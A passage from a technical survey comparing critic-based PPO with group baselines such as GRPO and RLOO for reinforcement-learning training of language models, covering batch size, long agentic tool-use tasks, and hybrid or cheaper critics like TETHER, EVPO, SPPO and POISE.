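A developer can remove the critic and enlarge the batch to compensate, but this may require more responses in total. In *Two Clocks*, Li and colleagues took eight gradient steps per batch and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. To reach 15% accuracy, GRPO needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many responses with batches of 4,096 as with batches of 512, and the increase was greatest at the highest learning rate.

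Large batches can still be worthwhile in long runs despite this drawback. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that runs with large batches improve more slowly at first but reach a higher final level. With small batches, performance on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, even while it was still rising on problems like those in training. A run that needs large batches for this reason is already in the range where a group baseline has mostly caught up with a critic.

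The best group size may also be larger in long runs. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained with GRPO on 32 prompts per update and varied the number of responses to each. The best number rose with the total budget, levelling off at 512 on easier problems and at a smaller number on hard ones. Larger groups also meant larger batches, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a better baseline from that of a larger batch. Wei and colleagues used groups of at most 16. Their gradient measurements suggest that, at 4,096 responses per update, a different group size would have made little difference.

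## Comparisons on long tasks with tools

An agent that repairs software or works in a terminal writes a command, reads the output, and repeats this dozens of times before a program checks the result. The whole attempt is treated as one response and usually receives one reward. Such tasks should suit a critic, and some developers have chosen one for them. But leave-one-out advantages have also beaten a critic on long tasks, and in two of the experiments below, changing the update rule alone made a large difference.

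### Why long attempts might favour a critic

The coding agents in *Li²SAO* (2026) may take up to 300 turns and an hour per attempt. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. Generating attempts took 82% of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training, so a critic would add relatively less to the total.

One reward also covers much more text. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an attempt can include 50 actions and over 20,000 tokens (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*). If the attempt succeeds, RLOO reinforces every action in it, including any that the agent later had to undo.

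Tools also add randomness. If a web search happens to return the right page first, the chance of success jumps, and only a baseline that changes during the attempt can account for that.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

RLOO normally waits for all the rewards in a group before it computes an advantage. Suppose one attempt in 20 takes an hour and the rest take ten minutes. A group of eight then has a 34% chance of taking an hour, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. An asynchronous system can work on other groups in the meantime, but while the finished attempts wait, the policy moves further from the version that produced them. With a critic, each attempt can go into training as soon as it ends.

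In *T1*, Yang and colleagues start 560 attempts for each batch of 512 and cancel those still running when the batch is full. They argue that a group method can't do this without losing the comparison it needs, but RLOO can compute its leave-one-out mean from any two or more finished attempts at a task. A more serious problem, which also affects PPO, is that the cancelled attempts come disproportionately from the hardest tasks.

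Discarding long attempts also changes what RLOO optimizes. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a web-search agent with a modified RLOO, which it prefers to GRPO because the advantages are unbiased. To keep training stable, it removes attempts that failed because of server errors, as well as those that grew too long or ran out of turns. Removing random server errors does no harm. For the overlong attempts, let $q$ be the probability that an attempt ends within the limits, and count the others as failures. The success rate among the kept attempts is $p/q$, and their expected gradient is

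$$\mathbb E[(R-b)\,z\mid\text{kept}]=\frac{\nabla p}{q}-\frac pq\cdot\frac{\nabla q}{q}=\nabla\Big(\frac pq\Big)$$

Training therefore maximizes the success rate among attempts that finish. An agent that finishes half its attempts and solves 60% of those would score higher than one that finishes every attempt and solves 50%, although the first agent solves only 30% of tasks overall.

### T1's choice of PPO

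Before committing to PPO, Yang and colleagues trained an agent with GRPO, using the same tasks, reward and hardware budget. The GRPO agent solved 46 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (51.7%) after both 10 and 20 training steps, and its training reward showed no trend. The PPO run, whose critic was as large as the policy, started from a model that solved 44 tasks.

| Training step | GRPO, tasks solved | PPO, tasks solved |
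|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 50 |
| 20 | 46 | 49 to 51 |
| 30 to 60 | no run | 49 to 51 |
| 70 | no run | 55 |
| 110 | no run | 57 |

GRPO's 51.7% comes from a run of 20 steps and PPO's final 64.0% from a run of 110, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. At equal steps, PPO led by three to five tasks, but repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint varied by about three tasks. GRPO's flat score doesn't rule out later improvement, because PPO's score was also flat from step 10 to step 60. A short trial was a reasonable way to choose a method when each step of the main run took about an hour, but it is weak evidence of which method would have scored higher in a full run.

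PPO also had a head start, because Yang and colleagues had pretrained its critic for one epoch on 14,601 other tasks. In an earlier run without pretraining, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6, far worse than predicting a constant, and was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. But better predictions didn't always help the policy. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate made its explained variance positive 20 steps sooner, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

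Besides the wait for slow attempts, Yang and colleagues give two main reasons for GRPO's result: groups with equal rewards give no gradient, and sampling each task several times leaves room for fewer tasks. Equal rewards should be less common here, because T1's reward gives partial credit. The argument about fewer tasks is stronger, since T1 had 15,000 to draw from. Wei and colleagues' terminal runs also give some support for T1's choice of PPO, which led at 512 attempts per update, the same batch size T1 used.

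### SAO: one attempt per task

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method that samples one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes. The critic gets two updates for every policy update, and its attention layers stay fixed because training them made its gradients unstable. When computing advantages, SAO skips the tool's output by using the critic's prediction just before the next command begins as the value after the last token of the current command.

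SAO also has its own update rule, which drops a token if the ratio of its current probability to the probability recorded during generation falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs). PPO's clipping would keep some of these tokens, depending on the sign of the advantage.

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Each update used 128 attempts. With GRPO, these were eight attempts at each of 16 problems, and with SAO, one attempt at each of 128 problems.

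| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's update rule | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its last scores before the collapse. Changing its update rule added 8 to 16 points. Replacing groups of attempts with single attempts and a critic then added about four more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, GRPO with the new update rule solved 27.0% and SAO solved 29.8%. That gap of 14 bugs is about one standard error of the difference between two independent scores.

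SAO's lead in mathematics also depended on how Hou and colleagues trained the critic. With one critic update per policy update, SAO scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.8% on BeyondAIME, about the same as GRPO under the same update rule. When they replaced the critic with a baseline that averaged the last eight rewards for each problem, single-attempt training scored 79.8% and 55.3%, almost the same as the starting model.

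SAO and GRPO with the same update rule performed about equally well for the first 400 steps, and a gap appeared only after that. A trial as short as T1's GRPO run would not have shown it.

Single attempts also suit feedback from users, who normally react to one answer. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training. SAO adapted quickly after each change. A baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly, because it still reflected the old preference.

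### One value per turn

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that tool use makes a token-level critic hard to train because most steps add one token to the text, but a tool call can add hundreds. Their method treats each turn as one action. It uses the critic's prediction at the end of each environment message, and the change between consecutive predictions gives an error for the whole turn. GAE combines these errors as usual, and all tokens in a turn share the resulting advantage.

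Bootstrapping reduces the final reward's weight much less when λ applies to turns rather than tokens. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, so in a ten-turn attempt, the final reward still has about 35% of its weight in the first turn's advantage. Token-level PPO had to keep both λ and the discount factor at 1 to stop the reward from fading.

The methods were tested on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

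| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO remained stable, it tied with token-level PPO, so the critic helped here mainly by preventing collapse. On Sokoban, both methods sampled 16 attempts per puzzle, so a wider range of puzzles doesn't explain PPO's stability.

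RLOO might well have collapsed too. When Li and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation in the WebShop runs with reasoning, which makes its advantages proportional to RLOO's, training still collapsed. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, and sampling more tasks with fewer attempts each only delayed the collapse. But other groups have trained GRPO successfully on both tasks, so the collapse isn't a general result about group baselines.

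In contrast, Hou and colleagues got better results with a token-level critic, which reached 89.8% on AIME 2025 after 400 steps, against 87.3% for the better of two turn-level versions. A turn in WebShop is often just a short thought and a click, but a turn in their mathematics runs can contain a long stretch of reasoning, and giving all of it the same advantage may lose useful detail.

### Leave-one-out advantages on AppWorld

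The best result for a leave-one-out baseline on long tasks comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). Its method, LOOP, combines leave-one-out advantages with PPO-style updates that clip each token's ratio. The experiments trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. These are the shares of test tasks completed:

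| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 50.8% |
| RLOO | 57.2% |
| GRPO | 58.0% |
| LOOP | 71.3% |

LOOP and PPO both use clipped updates, so the 20-point gap between them is better evidence about the critic than the gap between PPO and plain RLOO. LOOP also beat RLOO by 14 points, although both use the same kind of advantages, which again suggests that the update rule matters a lot.

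Each score averages five evaluations of one trained model, so the differences between scores could partly reflect chance variation in training. The paper also appeared a month before Yuan and colleagues published their fixes for critics on long responses, so a newer critic might have done better.

The supply of tasks may also have mattered. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents on AppWorld using only the final result as the reward, notes that an interactive environment has a limited pool of checkable tasks and that training has to revisit them many times. In that setting, a critic's ability to spread a batch over more tasks helps less than it did in T1.

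### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A group method can also estimate the value of individual actions without a critic. In GiGPO, by Feng and colleagues, attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. The method groups the actions taken from each repeated state and compares the rewards that followed, discounted for each step between the action and the reward.

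In one of their examples, two attempts reach the same results page. The first attempt opens the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. The second attempt clicks "next page" and fails. Suppose buying takes one step after opening the right item and each step multiplies the reward by 0.95. The three actions taken from the results page then compare as follows:

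| Action | Discounted reward | Minus the mean, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The method adds this step advantage to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt. The wrong item still gets a positive value because the agent recovered, and that value is lower than the right item's only because of the discount. If a state never repeats, the step advantage is zero and only the ordinary group advantage remains.

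The comparison is biased when an attempt visits the same state twice. The reward credited to opening the second item depends on the later decision to open the first, so it can't be an unbiased baseline for that decision. Averaging only over *other* attempts would fix this, for the same reason that separate trees work as baselines for branching agents.

In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the state groups contained at least two actions, and the extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that exact matches are harder to find in complex environments. An agent that edits files in a large software project may rarely return to exactly the same state.

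They also compared GiGPO with PPO, RLOO and GRPO, using three seeds for each method and groups of eight for the group methods. *One Act, Many Masks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Its PPO and RLOO results match the 2025 figures to the last decimal, including the spread between seeds, so they appear to be copied. Its GRPO and GiGPO results are new. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its 2025 GiGPO row is for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

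| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| GRPO, 2025 | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, 2026 | 69.5% | 62.8% | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| GiGPO, 2025 | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, 2026 | 90.1% | 73.8% | 93.5% | 72.1% |

RLOO clearly beat PPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model. With the larger model, PPO did better on both tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. All methods used the same hyperparameters, which may have hurt PPO. In the Turn-PPO experiments, slight changes to the learning rates could make PPO fail, and the critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's.

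With the larger model, GRPO's WebShop scores differ by almost ten points between the two papers, over three times the gap between PPO and RLOO. In the 2026 runs, GRPO beat GiGPO in that setting. The evidence that step-level comparisons help is much stronger on ALFWorld, where GiGPO beat GRPO by at least 12 points in both papers and at both model sizes.

Ma and colleagues' own method keeps the same advantages but changes the update by averaging the probability ratios of responses that lead to the same command in the same context. With the smaller model, this raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 69.5% to 83.3%, a gain almost as large as RLOO's lead over PPO there.

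### Estimators in released models

Hou and colleagues report that SAO, which combines single attempts with a critic, was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters (40 billion active per token). Their published comparisons with GRPO all use the 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2.

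## Cheaper critics and baselines that combine both sources

Venkatraman and colleagues describe the leave-one-out mean as an untrained critic whose only input is the siblings' rewards. An ordinary critic takes the prompt and the response so far as input, but nothing about the siblings. A baseline can also combine these inputs or use information that neither method normally has.

### Information a critic can use without bias

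As with any baseline, extra information doesn't bias the gradient if it is independent of token $t$, given the text before it.

| Extra input when judging token $t$ | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, rubric or solved puzzle | yes | fixed before the response begins |
| Sibling responses and their rewards | yes | independent of this response |
| Later tokens or later tool output | no | may depend on token $t$ |
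| The response's own reward | no | may depend on token $t$ |

The allowed inputs in this table help only because real critics are imperfect. A perfect critic would gain nothing from them, because the prompt already determines the correct answer and the sibling responses carry no further information about how this response will end. For example, an ordinary critic judging a half-finished Sudoku has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, while a critic with the solution only has to compare the two grids.

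### Informed critics against the group mean

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on three kinds of task. Reasoning Gym generates many types of puzzle. In CodeIO, the policy must give a program's output for a given input, or an input that produces a given output. In Sudoku, the policy fills one cell per turn.

| Task | $N$ | $k$ | Updates | Seeds | Extra input to the informed critic |
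|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 128 | 1 or 8 | 800 | 2 | correct answer |
| CodeIO | 128 | 4 | 650 | 3 | the other three responses and their rewards |
| Sudoku | 64 | 4 | 600 | 3 | solved grid |

The group baseline was Dr. GRPO's, the critics used λ = 1, and every method used the same update rule and number of responses. These are the rankings by training reward:

| Task | Best | Second | Third |
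|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, $k=8$ | informed critic | ordinary critic | group mean |
| CodeIO | informed critic | group mean | ordinary critic |
| Sudoku | informed critic | group mean | ordinary critic |

The informed critic also beat the ordinary one on Reasoning Gym with one response per prompt, a setting in which a group mean can't be used. Its lead was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt.

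All the methods sampled the same groups, so the critics had no advantage in the number of prompts. Whether a critic beat the group mean therefore depended on how well it predicted rewards. Part of the informed critic's lead could still come from a better estimate of the expected reward at the prompt, since a leave-one-out mean of three rewards adds about a third to the response noise.

The benefit probably won't be as large everywhere. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, giving the critic the answer and a solution changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

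Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a λ of 0.99989 on Reasoning Gym. At this value, the final reward keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Lowering λ this slightly from 1 clearly raised the reward with both critics. The main experiments may therefore understate how much a critic can help, and earlier studies that compared only 0.95 with 1 would have missed this effect.

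### TETHER: a weighted average of both baselines

A poorly trained critic can do worse than the group mean, especially early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, averages the two baselines and adjusts the weight as the critic improves:

$$b_{i,t}=(1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j+\rho\,\hat V_{i,t}$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, which gives RLOO. After each batch, TETHER finds the value of $\rho$ that would have given the smallest squared error in predicting that batch's rewards, then moves the current weight 5% of the way towards it. The new weight applies only to the next batch, because using it on the same batch would make each baseline depend on the response's own reward.

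Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time and samples four responses. At some point in the response, the true value $V_t$ has a variance of 0.05 between responses. The leave-one-out mean then has a squared error of $0.25/3=0.083$ from sampling, plus 0.05 because it doesn't follow these changes, or 0.133 in total. Let the critic's squared error be 0.067 and unrelated to the mean's error. The best weight is

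$$\rho=\frac{0.133}{0.133+0.067}=\frac23$$

| Baseline | Squared error | Expected squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| Critic | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Mixture, $\rho=2/3$ | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Exact value | 0 | 0.200 |

If the best weight stayed at two thirds, TETHER's actual weight would reach only 0.43 after 20 batches. The gain from mixing also shrinks when both baselines make similar errors. For example, a critic whose predictions stay flat misses the same changes in value as the group mean.

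TETHER beat the ordinary critic on Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of theorems for which the policy writes formal proofs. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, roughly matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku.

TETHER did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, which is odd because it gave the critic its largest weight there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the ordinary critic did badly on Sudoku because its early errors set the policy back, and that TETHER reduces this damage by starting from the group mean. But this doesn't explain why TETHER still did worse than the group mean itself. One possible reason is that TETHER chooses the weight to minimize prediction error without accounting for the length of the score function, so the weight may not minimize gradient noise. TETHER also uses one weight for the whole response, although a Sudoku critic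 should be more reliable when the grid is nearly full. Venkatraman and colleagues propose separate weights for different positions but haven't tested them.

### EVPO: switching the critic on and off

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, choose between the critic and the group mean with a switch based on the critic's explained variance. Let $e$ be the variance of the critic's errors and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of the reward given the text so far. Explained variance is then

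$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-\hat V_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}=1-\frac{\sigma^2+e}{\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)-e}{\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}$$

A constant baseline does not capture any of the variation in $V_t$, whereas a critic adds the variance of its own errors. If explained variance is negative, those errors are larger than the variation the critic should predict, and a constant would give less noisy advantages. EVPO computes explained variance for each group and uses the critic if the result is positive and the group mean otherwise. It would have used the group mean instead of T1's first critic, whose explained variance started far below zero.

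Pan and colleagues prove that this rule never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines, but the proof treats the group mean as exact. In the TETHER example, the critic's explained variance is $(0.05-0.067)/0.25\approx-0.07$, so EVPO would drop the critic, even though it is a better baseline than a mean of three rewards.

Explained variance is also unaffected by constant errors. A critic that predicts 0.3 too high everywhere has the same explained variance as one without the offset, but the offset adds 0.09 to the expected squared advantage. EVPO also sets the switch using the same rewards it then trains on, so the baseline depends on the response's own reward, which can bias the gradient.

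The results are good despite these flaws. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters on two grid games and WebShop, and one with 7 billion on mathematics. The table gives the best success rate during training on 32 validation prompts, with 16 attempts at each:

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
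| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The large gain on Sokoban fits the explanation that a bad early critic holds PPO back. On that task, PPO's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps. Learning became faster and more stable when Pan and colleagues either used the group mean for the first 50 steps or trained the critic for 200 steps before training the policy. The four-point gain on mathematics is weaker evidence because it rests on the best checkpoint for only 32 problems.

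A switching threshold of zero worked better than −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2. With higher thresholds, training collapsed late, when the policy needed the critic. Lower thresholds kept a poor critic in use and slowed early learning.

### A frozen value model

*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed value model instead of training a critic alongside the policy. The model estimates the probability of success on a new prompt from 256 of the policy's recent results on other prompts. The method combines this estimate with the group mean, giving the mean more weight when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

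With rewards of −1 and 1, four responses and a prediction of 0, the allowance for chance is a squared difference of $1/4$. If three responses are correct, the group mean is 0.5 and its squared difference from the prediction is also $1/4$, so the baseline stays at 0. If all four are correct, the mean is 1 and gets a weight of 0.75, so the baseline is 0.75. Each response then has an advantage of 0.25 before normalization, whereas RLOO would give it zero. The baseline is slightly biased because both the mean and its weight include the response's own reward.

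In mathematics training with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method with groups of four or eight responses outperformed GRPO with groups of 16, using the same total number of responses. Training with groups of one or two failed to converge. The value model took about 40 hours to train on 128 GPUs, so the method saves computation only if many runs share that value model.

### Smaller critics

A critic has an easier job if it only estimates the chance of success from the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train such a critic and give every token in a response the same advantage, as RLOO does. They sample one response per prompt. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for two policies distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

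| Method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| RLOO | 46.2% | 57.0% |
| GRPO, $k=8$ | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO, critic as large as the policy | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| SPPO, 1.5B critic | | 58.6% |

SPPO beat RLOO by only one to two points. It also beat PPO, even though SPPO's critic did not use the response and PPO's evaluated every token, so this token-level critic seems to have added more noise than it removed. SPPO reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster, partly because it generated one response per prompt instead of eight. Using the smaller critic for the 7-billion-parameter policy reduced memory use by 12.8%.

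Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, still predict a value for each token, but they average the predictions of two small critics. Two copies of the same pretrained model make nearly identical predictions if they train on the same data, so the method trains both critics on every prompt but splits the responses to each prompt between them.

One 1.7-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, for which two such critics were enough. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored about three points higher on four mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO. Peak memory was 20% lower than with a full-size critic.

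Part of the method's lead over GRPO comes from a change to the policy update, which skips the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most. Liu and colleagues consider these tokens uninformative. In a test that used each batch four times, this change alone added about six points. Their published algorithm also updates the critics on a batch before computing that batch's advantages, so the critics' predictions for a response can reflect its own reward and bias the gradient.

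### Reading values from the policy itself

A language model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute as it processes text, contain information about whether the model is likely to succeed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) uses them to replace the critic with a linear regression. Its method, POISE, samples two responses per prompt. The regression predicts the expected reward from hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and from measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens.

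POISE computes each response's baseline from the other response's hidden states. Because the two responses are independent, the gradient is unbiased, as in RLOO. RLOO with $k=2$ would use the other response's reward, which is always 0 or 1, whereas POISE uses an estimated probability.

Choi and colleagues trained two models on six kinds of task, with the same number of responses per update for every method. The table gives averages over 17 benchmarks:

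| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 1 | 57.2% | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

Both methods sampled the same number of prompts and responses, so the comparison with RLOO isolates the effect of a better baseline, which was a gain of about 1.6 points. RLOO is weakest with two responses per prompt, where estimating the baseline roughly doubles the response noise, so the gap would probably be smaller with a larger group. The same caveat applies to PPO's lead of about one point over RLOO.

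In a separate test on mathematics, the average score fell from 50.1% to 40.7% when each response's baseline was set from its own hidden states and so was not independent of the response. Hidden states at the end of a response contain information about whether it is correct, so the baseline moves towards the response's own reward and cancels part of the learning signal.

The regression also predicted success rates on new prompts better than a separately trained critic did. On one mathematics dataset, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured rates, compared with 0.68 for the critic's. But the critic's only input was the prompt, and both were trained on just 4,096 examples, which may be too few to train a whole network well.

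### The price in complexity

| Method | Responses per prompt | Extra model | Advantage varies by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TETHER | 4 or 8 | full-size critic | yes |
| EVPO | a group | PPO's critic | only when the critic is on |
| V0.5 | 4 to 16 | frozen value model | no |
| SPPO | 1 | critic, can be small | no |
| Asymmetric PPO | a group, 32 worked best | two small critics | yes |
| POISE | 2 | linear regression | no |

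TETHER and EVPO combine the baselines of both methods, so they require a group of responses to each prompt and also a trained critic. EVPO keeps the critic in memory even when the switch is off. TETHER needed the same two extra eight-GPU machines as the ordinary critic, and Venkatraman and colleagues didn't test whether using that compute for more responses would have helped as much.

POISE adds the least computation, because the policy already computes the hidden states during training. It still needs software to extract them and refit the regression after every batch. In the six-task runs, Choi and colleagues used separate regressions for mathematics, code and everything else, which requires a label for each prompt. Like RLOO, POISE doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. Choi and colleagues leave token-level predictions and long agent tasks to future work.
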